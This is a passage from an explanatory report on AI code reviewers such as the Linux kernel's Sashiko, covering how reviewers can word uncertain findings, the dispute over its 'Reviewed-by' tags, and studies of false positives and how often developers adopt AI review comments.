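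Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations. The pharmacists made few recommendations, and only after reviewing the case, so comparing them with the alert software isn't fair. Still, an AI reviewer that labels most of its comments "critical" resembles the alert system, while one that names the unsafe caller is closer to the pharmacists.

### How people read expressions of doubt

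An AI reviewer can also express its confidence in ordinary words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when a language model introduced it with different phrases. These are some of the results:

| Words before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
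| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the gap between the first three phrases and the rest is much too large to be. People treated almost any version of "not sure" as a reason not to rely on the answer.

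That is sensible for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, but not for a suspected use-after-free. The code's author only has to think the concern is worth ten minutes, not believe it. Chat models also use "I'm not sure" very often. It appeared 2,338 times in the text the researchers collected, about three times as often as the next most common expression of doubt. A reader who sees it on every other comment can learn little from it.

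Hedging can stop people from accepting wrong answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. This seems to be because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

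Kim and colleagues also tried impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but". The effects were similar but weaker, and not statistically significant. One significant result and one non-significant result don't prove that the two phrasings differ, so the study doesn't establish that an AI reviewer must write "I". A code reviewer can avoid choosing between them by writing "this review did not read the callers", which is more informative than either.

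A long explanation can make readers too confident in a concern, even a carefully hedged one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants generally overestimated this likelihood, and more so when the explanations were longer. The researchers call the difference between the model's confidence and the reader's a "calibration gap". A second difference, the "discrimination gap", is between how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence.

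Three paragraphs on use-after-free bugs in general could make a 30% suspicion about the kernel patch look like a 70% one. They would also make the review longer, and developers already complain about verbosity.

The participants in these experiments judged answers to questions, not comments on their own code. A patch's author knows things about the code that the reviewer doesn't, and may be less easily swayed. In its design guidance, Microsoft gives "I am 60% confident that…" as an example of useful hedging, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises teams to test them with their own users.

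A little evidence comes from code review itself, in a discussion on the Linux news site LWN. In *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) worries that developers may introduce new bugs in response to false positives that are too convincing. Another reader replied that this seemed overblown, because they had never seen the kernel reviewer Sashiko be wrong when it firmly called something a bug. They said its less certain comments were lower in quality but often pointed to code that was hard to read. If other developers have the same experience, they can already use Sashiko's wording to judge how certain a concern is, even without numbers.

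### What human reviewers' labels mean

Human reviewers label comments too, but mostly to show whether the author has to act. Google's public guide for reviewers suggests putting "Nit" before a minor point, and "Optional" or "Consider" before a suggestion that the author may decline. Without these labels, authors may treat every comment as mandatory.

Conventional Comments is a format that any team can adopt. Each comment starts with a label such as "issue", "suggestion", "nitpick" or "question", and the reviewer can add "blocking" or "non-blocking" in brackets.

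Neither system has a label for confidence. The closest is "question" in Conventional Comments, which is meant for a potential concern that the reviewer isn't sure is relevant. For the kernel patch, "question (blocking)" would fit quite well. It means that the code may be fine, but someone should find out before the patch goes in.

"Nit" would be a bad label for an uncertain concern, because it marks the point as unimportant. Authors are right to skip nits when they are busy. If an AI reviewer uses the same label for serious concerns that it can't prove, authors will skip those too.

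### What an uncertain comment should contain

A label has room for one or two facts about a concern, and the author of the kernel patch needs six:

| Part of the comment | For the kernel patch | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The suspected failure | Another task deletes the object after the unlock, and the last line reads freed memory | The author doesn't know what to look for |
| What the reviewer checked | The changed function | The author can't judge the evidence |
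| What it did not check | The function's callers | The author may assume that the reviewer read them |
| What would settle the matter | Whether every caller holds a reference until the function returns | The author has to work out where to start |
| Severity | High, because the bug could crash the machine or let an attacker in | The author may put it off |
| Confidence | About 3 in 10 | The author may take the bug as proven, or ignore it |

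An AI reviewer can easily fail to mention what it did not check. A comment that accurately describes the lock, the object and the last line seems thorough, even though the answer is in files the reviewer never opened. Adding one short sentence about what was not checked corrects this impression.

A false alarm takes less time to dismiss if the reviewer states what would settle the concern. If the concern depends on whether every caller holds a reference, an author who already knows that they all do can dismiss it in seconds. Meta's engineers could similarly reject false alarms quickly because they were asked about one specific change in behaviour.

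The reviewer should give a number only if someone has checked how often its past claims were right. "About 3 in 10 concerns like this have been real" is better than "I am 30% confident" because the reader can see where the number comes from. Without such a record, the reviewer should leave out the number and just describe the evidence.

All this fits into four or five sentences. The suspected failure and its severity should come first, because many authors will stop reading if those don't seem worth their time.

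### Three comments on the kernel patch

Suppose first that the reviewer has only the patch and can't open other files. (If it could, it should trace the callers before commenting.) Its calibrated confidence is 30%, and it might write:

> This possible use-after-free is high severity and unconfirmed. `notify(obj->owner)` reads `obj` after the unlock. If another task deletes `obj` in between, this line reads freed memory. This review covered only the changed function, not its callers. The code is safe if every caller holds a reference until the function returns. About 3 in 10 concerns like this have been real.

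A bad version claims too much:

> Critical use-after-free vulnerability. Accessing `obj` after releasing the lock leads to memory corruption and possible privilege escalation. Move the access inside the lock.

This version presents a resemblance as a fact and gives the author no reason to check the callers. Following it could also add a bug to code that may have been correct. If the author moves the last line inside the lock and `notify` needs the same lock, the function will deadlock.

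Next, the reviewer searches the repository and finds a caller, `cancel_job()`, that takes no reference. The confidence rises to 60%:

> This is probably a use-after-free, which would be high severity. `cancel_job()` calls this function without holding a reference to `obj`. If another task deletes `obj` after the unlock, `notify(obj->owner)` reads freed memory. I did not establish when the driver deletes these objects. Can it delete them while jobs are running, or only at shutdown? About 6 in 10 concerns with this kind of evidence have been real.

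The bad version here is too vague:

> There may potentially be a lifetime issue in some code paths. Please ensure that all callers handle references correctly.

The reviewer has already found the suspicious caller, but the comment makes the author look for it again. The words "may potentially" also make the concern sound weaker than the one at 30%, although the evidence is now much better.

Finally, the reviewer writes a test that fails:

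> The attached test reproduces a high-severity use-after-free. In the test, `cancel_job()` calls this function while a second task removes the device, which deletes `obj`. The kernel's memory checker reports that `notify(obj->owner)` then reads freed memory. The test adds a 10-millisecond delay after the unlock, so it does not show how often this would happen in normal use. The test passes if `cancel_job()` takes a reference first.

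This comment needs no confidence figure, because the author can run the test. It still admits what the test leaves open, in this case how often the bug would occur. A bad version hedges out of habit:

> I'm not completely sure, but could there be a use-after-free here? Full log attached.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, nobody relied on answers that followed phrases such as "I'm not completely sure." If an AI reviewer uses such a phrase, the code's author, when in a hurry, might never open the log that proves the bug.

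### Should an AI reviewer ask questions?

The comment at 60% ends with a question. Human reviewers often voice doubt this way, and developers disagree about whether a machine should.

Kernel developer Paolo Bonzini thinks the objection to false positives is partly about what they are called. Commenting on LWN in *Everyone insane or what?* (pbonzini, 2026), Bonzini notes that human maintainers' reviews also contain false positives, but "we just call them questions". Bonzini found that Sashiko's comments took about as much effort to deal with as a maintainer's. On one recent patch series, it found six things worth changing, including a few small bugs and some places that needed better code comments. Bonzini recommends it to developers who want a second opinion on their complex changes, but doesn't think maintainers should have to read its reports yet.

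Another commenter, pm215, objected that a human reviewer learns something when the author answers a mistaken question, while a tool's false positives "help nobody". Bonzini replied that even a mistaken report can reveal that the code needs a comment, for example when a problem can't occur now but might after a later change. pm215 thought a false positive takes the author the same work however sophisticated the tool is, because the author still has to understand the report, find the mistake and dismiss it.

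A Microsoft engineer who works on Linux took the objection further in a blog post. When two people discuss a patch and leave the code unchanged, both usually learn something, so neither feels they have wasted their time. When one of them is a machine, only the person puts in any effort. The engineer also points out that patch authors can't tell whether a model's question comes from something it detected or from people's tendency to write such questions in that context. It is worse if a maintainer insists on a reply, because the author then has to make a show of defending correct code against a machine.

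Part of this objection depends on how the reviewer works, since a team could save authors' replies and include them in later reviews. The engineer doubts this would help much, because the same finding rarely comes up twice. But a reply can still help the reviewer judge related findings, such as other suspicions about the same driver.

The objection is much stronger when the reviewer could have found the answer itself. "Does every caller hold a reference?" sounds polite, but the author may need an hour to do a search that a program could do in minutes. A human reviewer who asks it is saving their own limited time, but an AI reviewer with access to the repository doesn't have that excuse.

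An AI reviewer should ask only about what it can't easily learn from the code, such as what the author intended or how a device behaves. It should state its concern before the question, since a bare question hides how confident the reviewer is. From the comment at 60%, the author can see what the reviewer found and why the answer matters, and can probably reply in one line.

The Microsoft engineer suggests letting kernel developers reject an AI's finding on instinct, without having to prove it wrong. A long-term record could then show developers whether their instincts have blind spots, although the engineer fears that others would use such records against them. Rejecting on instinct is reasonable for a weak concern about a minor issue, but riskier for a use-after-free with a named caller. People can be confidently wrong about these bugs, as was the programmer who argued with Coverity's staff.

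### What "no findings" can claim

An AI reviewer also has to choose its wording when it finds no problems. In May 2026, there was an argument on the Linux kernel's mailing lists because the AI reviewer Sashiko had begun to post the tag "Reviewed-by" on patches in which it found none. Kernel tags are short lines that record who wrote, tested or approved a patch.

Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, demanded an end to Reviewed-by tags from the AI reviewer Sashiko. The Linux kernel's documentation defines the tag as a statement of opinion that the patch is appropriate and has no serious problems left. Kozlowski argued that a tool can't hold an opinion or write "I state that", and complained that Sashiko's comments were mostly noise. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that no rule forbade the tag. Roeck had found Sashiko's feedback more trustworthy than human reviews,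 and had seen it catch real bugs in patches that people had already tagged as reviewed.

Others raised more practical problems in the thread that Kozlowski started. Konstantin Ryabitsev said that the tag makes its owner responsible for the change. If someone later finds a fault, kernel tools automatically message everyone whose tag is on it, and messages to a bot's address may not reach anyone. Jani Nikula noted that people build a record as reviewers, so maintainers know how much to trust their approval. The quality of Sashiko's reviews depends on its model and the money spent on each review, and either can change while the name Sashiko stays the same. Nikula found Sashiko's criticisms easier to deal with than its approvals, because when Sashiko says only that a patch looks good, nobody can tell how thorough the review was.

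Roman Gushchin, who works on Sashiko, explained that the tag was only meant to save maintainers from having to visit its website to see whether a review had finished. Gushchin paused the tags, and developers proposed several replacements:

- Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the documentation for "Reviewed-by" with human reviewers in mind, suggested a separate tag, "Scanned-by".
- Theodore Ts'o thought such a tag should name the model and its version. But it still wouldn't reveal what the scan had found, so Ts'o preferred a link to the review.
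- Mauro Carvalho Chehab disliked any tag of this kind, because two runs of a language model on the same patch can give different results. Chehab wanted patches to mention an AI review only if it had led to a change.
- Greg Kroah-Hartman proposed an ordinary sentence that kernel tools would not mistake for a tag, along the lines of "Tool XXXX reports that all is good", followed by a link.

Gushchin accepted the last of these. It solves Ryabitsev's problem, but "all is good" still claims too much, because an AI reviewer only knows that it found nothing. In the Linux Foundation's test, Sashiko missed 46.4% of the bugs. Suppose that 10% of patches contain a bug, that Sashiko misses 46.4% of the buggy ones, and that it finds nothing to report in 80% of the sound ones. The chance that a patch with no findings has a bug is then

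(0.10 × 0.464) / (0.10 × 0.464 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 6%

The review has reduced the risk from 10% to 6%. That is useful, but a maintainer who reads "all is good" and skips their own review could easily end up worse off. (Only the 46.4% comes from Sashiko's test. The other two figures are illustrative.)

A reviewer with a 31% threshold will not report a concern at 25%, and an author who sees "no findings" will assume it found no concerns at all. The reviewer could instead say that it found nothing above its threshold and offer the weaker concerns on request. A security team might want to read them even if the author doesn't.

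Silence is ambiguous as well. SeongJae Park asked in the thread for notices when a review fails, which usually happens because Sashiko can't apply the patch to the code. Without one, a developer who hears nothing can't tell whether the reviewer found no problems or never ran. For the kernel patch, a more careful message might be:

> The automated review finished and found no concerns above the reporting threshold. It covered the changed function and the 14 direct callers found by search, but not calls through stored pointers. It did not run the code. The link lists one weaker concern and the model and settings used. This is not a Reviewed-by tag.

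Even a message this short can become a nuisance if it arrives by email for every patch without problems. Kozlowski asked that Sashiko send such messages only to people who request them, as another kernel bot already does when a build succeeds. Gushchin replied that each subsystem's maintainers had chosen their own settings. But some had chosen to send the reviews to a whole mailing list, where not every subscriber had asked for them. A status line next to the patch would give maintainers the same information without interrupting anyone.

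## What happened when AI reviewers were put to work

Kernel developers discuss patches on public mailing lists, so anyone can read what happened after Sashiko was introduced there in March 2026. Within days, they disagreed about how often it was wrong, partly because they were counting different things.

### Sashiko's stages and their cost

Roman Gushchin of Google announced the system on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists, and Google pays for the computing.

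Each review has nine stages, according to SourcePulse's *sashiko by sashiko-dev*. In the first, as Sashiko's documentation explains, the model examines the patch's purpose and looks for design flaws and changes that would break existing programs. Later stages cover the implementation, security and hardware. Gushchin divided the work this way because current models are bad at looking for several kinds of problem at once. After finding a memory leak, for example, a model stops checking for locking problems. Gushchin also found that running the same review several times and combining the results produces a better review.

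Reviewing an average patch takes 3.5 million tokens, and a series can contain many patches. Gushchin tried running Sashiko on a laptop, which processed a few hundred tokens per second. At 300 tokens per second, an average patch would take more than three hours.

The dollar cost depends heavily on the model. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reproducers for Sashiko's concerns. With one model, the system used 13 million input tokens and cost $0.21 per concern. With another, it used 27 million and cost $2.08, nearly five times as much per input token.

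### The test on 1,000 old bugs

In the test described earlier, Sashiko found about 53% of 1,000 recent kernel bugs that developers had already fixed. A kernel fix usually carries a "Fixes" tag naming the change that introduced the bug, so Gushchin could run Sashiko on that change and check whether it found the problem. Better models and instructions had raised the rate from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin doubts that any reviewer could reach 100%, because some of the bugs were build failures or performance problems that are very hard to see by reading code.

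Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, because Gushchin chose only bugs that had to be fixed after the patch went in. The test therefore shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that people miss, but not whether it finds more bugs than people do. The first is more useful to know for a team that already has human reviewers.

The 53% may be somewhat high for new patches. If the developers adjusted their instructions while testing on the same 1,000 bugs, they will have favoured ones that happen to suit those bugs. Sashiko is probably also weaker on bugs like the use-after-free in the four-line kernel patch, since Gushchin says complex locking problems are still really hard even for the best models.

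### How many comments were wrong?

False positives were harder to measure because nobody has a set of kernel changes known to be free of bugs. An early version of Sashiko's documentation put the rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and described most of the false positives as a grey zone.

Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the kernel's memory management code, was less impressed. Stoakes thought Sashiko got quite a lot wrong and produced much more noise than Claude did when Stoakes ran it with Chris Mason's instructions, on which Sashiko was based. On one of Stoakes's own patch series, the split between noise and signal was "about maybe 50/50", but the review was still worth having because it found a number of real bugs, which Stoakes fixed.

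The two estimates can both be right. Gushchin's announcement describes Sashiko as rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicky. A busy maintainer will call a correct but trivial remark noise, even though it isn't a false positive by the documentation's definition. Google's analyser teams would have counted such a remark as an effective false positive if the developer did nothing about it.

Mason's instructions may have produced fewer comments because they were stricter. Gushchin believed they were weighted so heavily towards avoiding false positives that the reviewer missed real bugs, but had no figures to support this.

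### Morton's proposal and Stoakes's objection

Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory management code, wanted to require patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Stoakes and other maintainers objected, according to *The role of LLMs in patch review*, an article by Daroc Alden on the Linux news site LWN.

Morton's case rested partly on a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes pointed out that this was the share of reviews that found an actual bug, not the share of comments that were correct (Exelbierd, 2026, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*). A review with one comment that identifies a real bug and four that are wrong counts as a hit, but the code's author has to deal with all five.

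Exelbierd's own data make it possible to estimate the difference. In 204 reviews of memory management patches, Exelbierd found 466 comments, or about 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contain exactly one real bug and the rest contain none, then 0.6 / 2.3, or about 26%, of comments are right. If each comment instead has the same independent chance *q* of being right, then

1 − (1 − *q*)^2.3 = 0.6

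and *q* is about 33%. The figure would reach 60% only if the comments in a review were either all right or all wrong. So Morton's hit rate probably means that between a quarter and a half of comments identified real bugs, although some of the others may have been useful in smaller ways.

If 33% of comments identify a bug, Morton's rule would make authors answer two comments that don't for every one that does. In *Neat*, a developer writing on LWN as calvinowens (2026) often found it instructive to work out why a false comment was wrong, but could see why somebody in a hurry would resent it. Sashiko had correctly spotted a mistake in the developer's patch, but its suggested fixes only caused confusion.

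Some options are gentler than making everyone respond. Gushchin considered emailing only reviews that reported serious bugs, or sending every review to the patch's author but copying the maintainers only when a concern was serious. Stoakes didn't want any reviews by email yet, but was already checking Sashiko's website. That was a better reception than Google's web page of FindBugs warnings got, perhaps because Sashiko's results were about patches people were working on at the time.

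### Comments on code the patch didn't change

Exelbierd suspected that some of the frustration had nothing to do with false positives. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it may report bugs that were there already, and the author may be annoyed to receive somebody else's bug. To test this, Exelbierd sorted the 466 comments by searching for about 50 kinds of phrase, such as "this patch adds" or "not introduced by this patch":

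| What the comment is about | Share of comments | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The patch itself | 72% | 74 words |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| A bug that was already there | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclear | 8% | 47 words |

The 9% was unevenly spread. Old bugs didn't come up in 81% of the reviews, but in the other 19% they took up more than a quarter of the text on average, or about 19 lines, and in a few they took up at least three quarters. So about one author in five was told about a bug they hadn't written and had to decide whether it was now their job to fix it.

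The true share of old bugs is probably above 9%, because the search could recognise an old bug only if Sashiko had described it as old. If Sashiko attributed an old bug to the patch, the search would count the comment as one about the patch.

Some concerns are about how a patch interacts with existing code. The suspected use-after-free, for example, depends on what the function's callers do. Comments about these interactions are the longest because Sashiko has to describe the existing code before it can explain what the patch breaks. Exelbierd thinks they are also the hardest for a human reviewer to produce. A strict length limit could therefore do the most harm to some of the most valuable comments.

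Exelbierd also checked whether Sashiko kept reporting the same bugs on different patches, and found almost no repetition. Across 16 parts of the kernel, only one pair of comments was very similar, and both were on similar patches by one author. However, Sashiko had been public for only two weeks. The check also compared wording, so it would miss a bug that the model described differently each time.

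None of this measures whether the comments were correct. Someone who knows the code would have to check each one, and Exelbierd didn't attempt that.

### Fewer false alarms, but new complaints

In figures from 1,500 email threads, available by May 2026, about 85% of Sashiko's findings were true, 10% were false, and the rest were not clearly either. Almost 97% of the findings rated critical or high severity were accurate.

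These numbers are much better than Stoakes's impression in March, and they support Gushchin's idea of copying in maintainers only for serious concerns. But a true finding may not be worth reporting, so a reviewer whose findings are 85% true can still produce a lot of noise. If the verdicts came from developers' replies, they also exclude every finding that nobody answered.

Developers still complained that Sashiko found something new each time they resubmitted a patch, that it repeated issues they already knew about, and that its prose was wordy. More accurate comments wouldn't solve any of these problems, though saving authors' replies for later reviews could reduce the repetition.

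We should expect a reviewer that finds about half of the bugs to report new ones on every resubmission. Suppose a patch has four bugs and each review has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. The first review finds two on average. The author fixes them and resubmits, and the second review finds one of the remaining two. The third has an even chance of finding the last. Every comment is correct, but the author has to revise the patch two or three times when once could have been enough. Running more passes before sending the first review would help, but would add to the 3.5 million tokens.

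### Most reviews get no answer

Wu and colleagues collected a month of Sashiko's emails and counted how many got a reply and how many of the reported bugs developers confirmed. They did the same for Syzbot, an automated system that runs the kernel with generated inputs and reports crashes. They also used their own system, ReproCue, to write reproducers for 100 recent Sashiko reviews that had reported a problem. It succeeded for 49, and the researchers posted these to the mailing lists:

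| Message | Answered | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko's review | 21.2% | 9.3% |
| Syzbot's crash report | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| Reproducer for a Sashiko concern | 71.4% | 69.4% |

More than 9.3% of Sashiko's concerns may be real. Developers answer Syzbot's reports no more often than Sashiko's, even though Syzbot reports crashes that have actually happened. They may fix a bug without replying, or have no time. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which 55% of kernel patches got no response over the past year.

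The replies do suggest that developers have more doubts about Sashiko. They confirmed the bug in 84% of their replies to Syzbot but only 44% of their replies to Sashiko. (Another AI reviewer, which checks patches to a part of the kernel called BPF, did no worse than that. In an evaluation that Wu and colleagues cite, 16 of its 48 reviews were incorrect.)

The last row of the table makes reproducers look better than they are, because it leaves out the 51 concerns that ReproCue couldn't reproduce, including any false ones. A fairer comparison counts all 100 reviews. Developers confirmed 34 bugs, so the rate is 34% even if they would have confirmed none of those 51 concerns. That is more than three times Sashiko's 9.3%. Developers may be more willing to answer a researcher than a bot, which could explain some of the difference.

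The reproducers also show that at least 49 of the 100 Sashiko reviews described a failure that could happen. Each of the other 51 may have been wrong, or may have described a real bug that ReproCue failed to trigger. In a separate test, ReproCue failed to trigger 36 of 100 known bugs.

One of the 49 was a use-after-free in code that monitors memory use. The patch stops two monitoring tasks and then frees the data of both. But if stopping the first task fails, the function returns early and the second keeps running, so it may use freed memory. Sashiko's review explained this but not how to trigger the failure. ReproCue found that a failed memory allocation would trigger it, built a kernel that makes allocations fail on purpose, and ran the code until the kernel's memory checker reported the bug.

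ReproCue took 73 minutes per review on average with the cheaper model. In one earlier dispute over an AI review, the bug was acknowledged about 50 hours after the review was written, after somebody had posted a reproducer. ReproCue produced one for the same bug in about an hour. That is one hand-picked example, but delay matters in code review. By the time ReproCue had reproduced another use-after-free, the patch was already in the main version of the kernel.

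### What developers at Microsoft reported

Sashiko's users are kernel developers, many of whom had chosen to receive its reviews. Newman and colleagues studied a broader group at Microsoft, where AI review is routine. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026.

Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI themselves to review code, and most of these did so at least half the time. They generally liked the results: 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. It had made reviewing faster for 68% and slower for 11%.

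The same developers reported frequent problems with AI comments:

| Problem | Developers who met it at least half of the time |
|---|---|
| The comments missed important issues | 54% |
| They were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| They were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many of them | 39% |
| They were inaccurate | 35% |
| They were hard or slow to verify | 28% |
| They repeated the same mistakes | 28% |
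| They were duplicates | 16% |

These percentages are shares of developers, so the 35% is not a false-positive rate for comments. More developers complained about wordiness and nitpicks than about inaccuracy. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues' participants had complained more about difficulty understanding an analyser's results than about false positives. Missed issues were the most common problem, so a team that only raised its reviewer's threshold for reporting concerns would reduce some of these complaints but cause more issues to be missed.

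In the survey, which had a 9% response rate, 4% of developers said they mostly ignored AI comments on changes they were reviewing, and 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. However, 45% said that the change's author didn't engage with the AI's comments at least half of the time. The first two figures may make alert fatigue look rarer than it was, since people may be more generous about their own diligence than about their colleagues', and developers who had stopped caring about AI review were probably less likely to respond.

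Some interviewees did describe fatigue. One said the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it, which matches Coverity's experience with the first few reports. Another let an AI reviewer post comments automatically until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and goes through the results before posting any. Such filtering was common in the survey, where 46% chose which AI comments to post and 39% edited them first, while 23% let the AI post automatically.

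Newman and colleagues looked at whether AI review makes it easier for developers to keep up, as it should if it speeds up reviewing. They asked developers whether they used AI for review, whether they saw AI comments on other people's changes, and how often they did each. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty handling the number of pull requests, and developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty than those who didn't.

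AI review probably didn't cause the extra difficulty. One interviewee wrote a review agent because pull requests had become so numerous and large that reviewing them could have filled eight hours a day. Others may have turned to AI for the same reason, and a one-time survey can't separate this from any effect of the tool. AI also writes much of the code under review, so a team that uses AI heavily may review each change faster and still fall behind. To measure the effect of AI review alone, a company would have to introduce it to randomly chosen teams and compare their backlogs with those of other teams.

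### How often developers adopt AI suggestions

Public repositories record what developers did, so studying them avoids the problems of asking developers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source GitHub projects, up to November 2025. Each conversation was attached to particular lines of code, and in some the reviewer suggested replacement lines that the code's author could apply directly.

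The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if someone later changed the same lines, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change survived in the merged version. The last two rows below are calculated from their totals:

| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Adoption rate | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Suggestions adopted | about 14,500 | about 14,600 |
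| Suggestions not adopted | about 11,200 | about 73,400 |

AI and human reviewers contributed almost the same number of adopted suggestions, but developers had to deal with more than six times as many unadopted suggestions from AI reviewers as from human reviewers.

An author who ignores a human reviewer may not get the change approved, whereas ignoring a bot often has no consequences. Human suggestions would therefore probably be adopted more often even if the AI suggestions were equally good. Some of the human accounts may also have been posting AI-written text.

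A suggestion that nobody adopted may still have been right about the problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, and the problem didn't need fixing or had already been dealt with in 16.4%. But in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in another 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it, although the researchers found no matching change. So developers accepted the concern raised by about 35% of these suggestions.

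However, about 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply. Developers may have silently agreed or disagreed, or never read the comment, and the repository looks the same whether they disagreed or didn't read it.

The adoption rate also covers only comments that include replacement code. Cursor's reviewer usually described a defect without proposing a fix, so most of its comments don't count towards the rate. A good comment about the kernel patch wouldn't count either, because the reviewer should ask about the callers before anyone rewrites the function.

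In these projects, about 43% of human comments on human-written code contained a question, compared with 4% of AI comments. Nearly 88% of the AI comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a correction without a question. The AI reviewers were unlikely to have been sure in so many cases, although the kernel developers' argument about machine questions showed that not every doubt should become a question. The AI comments were also harder to read, scoring about 43 on a readability scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 70 for human comments.

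Developers adopted 16.7% of AI reviewers' suggestions about defects and 16.8% of their suggestions for improving code. Defects usually do more harm than untidy code, so developers would probably have acted on the defect reports more often if they had trusted them.

### Before, during or after the human review

An AI comment can also affect what a human reviewer notices elsewhere in the change. In a controlled experiment, Tufano and colleagues planted problems in code and measured how an AI-written review affected the problems people found, the time they took and the way they worked. Based on this work, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* that highlighting certain lines can make reviewers miss important problems in others.

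The experimenters planted the problems, so they knew what each person had missed, which nobody knows in an ordinary review. But planted problems may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the effect could be larger or smaller in daily work.

The effect would make a false or trivial comment more harmful. If an AI reviewer comments on a variable name at the top of the kernel patch, a human reviewer may spend less time on the last line, where the use-after-free would be. The threshold for reporting a concern should then account for attention lost in the same review as well as in later ones.

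Aðalsteinsson and colleagues compared two ways of using an AI assistant at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten developers each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, the assistant gave them a summary and a list of concerns before they started, while for the other it responded only when asked.

Most participants preferred to see the AI's review first, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some wanted the silent version for code they knew well. One worried about being "a bit colored" by the AI's list and missing other problems, which is the effect Tufano and colleagues studied.

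The first version had an advantage in the comparison, because it gave developers a review and also answered their questions, while the silent version only answered questions. The researchers set out only to learn what developers liked, and people may well prefer the version that makes them miss more bugs. With ten volunteers and two pull requests, the study also can't show which version leads people to find more bugs.

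One participant suggested a compromise in which the assistant summarises the change, the developer looks for problems alone, and the assistant then reports any others. The developer would get help with unfamiliar code without knowing in advance where the assistant had found fault. Neither study tested this order.

Another participant thought the AI's review would be more useful to the author before anyone else saw the change. Developers at Microsoft likewise rated a review by the author or an AI tool before the human review as the most helpful strategy in Newman and colleagues' survey. The timing probably matters because the author still has the code in mind, which would also explain why Facebook's developers fixed most of Infer's warnings during review but almost none from its overnight list. A false alarm at this stage also takes up only the author's time and can't distract the human reviewer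 from other lines.

But the author has to be able to recognise a false alarm. One of the Microsoft interviewees had seen people introduce new problems by changing their code to match AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense. This is more likely when an AI also wrote the code, because an author who can't explain the kernel patch, for example, can't tell whether every caller holds a reference. In the survey, 49% of developers said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often.

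## Measuring usefulness and learning from dismissed comments

To improve an AI reviewer, a team needs to know which of its comments were worth making. Having an expert check every comment would cost too much, so most teams look at what developers did next. The usual measure is the resolution rate:

resolution rate = comments followed by a change to the code they point at / all comments

Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, and developers respond like this (the numbers are illustrative):

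| | Author changes the code | Author leaves the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real defect | 30 | 30 |
| False alarm | 10 | 30 |

The resolution rate is 40%, although 60% of the comments were right. Half of the comments that authors dismissed were about real defects, and a quarter of the comments they acted on led to changes in code that had nothing wrong with it. A reviewer with only 40 correct comments out of 100 would get the same score if authors judged every comment correctly.

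### Why developers dismiss comments

Written replies give the clearest view of what a dismissal means. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that had received a reply from a developer. They sorted a sample by hand and used a language model for the rest:

| What the reply showed | Share of answered comments |
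|---|---|
| The developer accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| It started a discussion between people | 7.3% |
| The developer rejected it as a false alarm | 24.4% |
| It was valid, but went against a deliberate trade-off or a preference | 23.6% |
| It was outside the purpose of the change | 5.7% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 2.6% |

Fewer than half of the rejections were for false alarms. In one of the other cases, CodeRabbit asked for error handling that the author had deliberately left out of a prototype. Some of the "false alarms" may have been real problems, because the table records the developer's opinion. For example, the programmer who wrongly told Coverity's staff that freed memory was safe to read would have been recorded as rejecting a false alarm.

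Lack of time is another reason. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, read 470 discussions of AI comments that nobody had marked as resolved. Developers had put off the work in 25 of them and called the comment incorrect in 67. In 114, they had accepted the comment but not closed the discussion.

Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in the selected projects got a reply, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree. Buttons such as Tricorder's "Not useful" take less effort than a reply, but ByteDance found that developers rarely liked or disliked its AI reviewer's comments either.

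### One reviewer, several resolution rates

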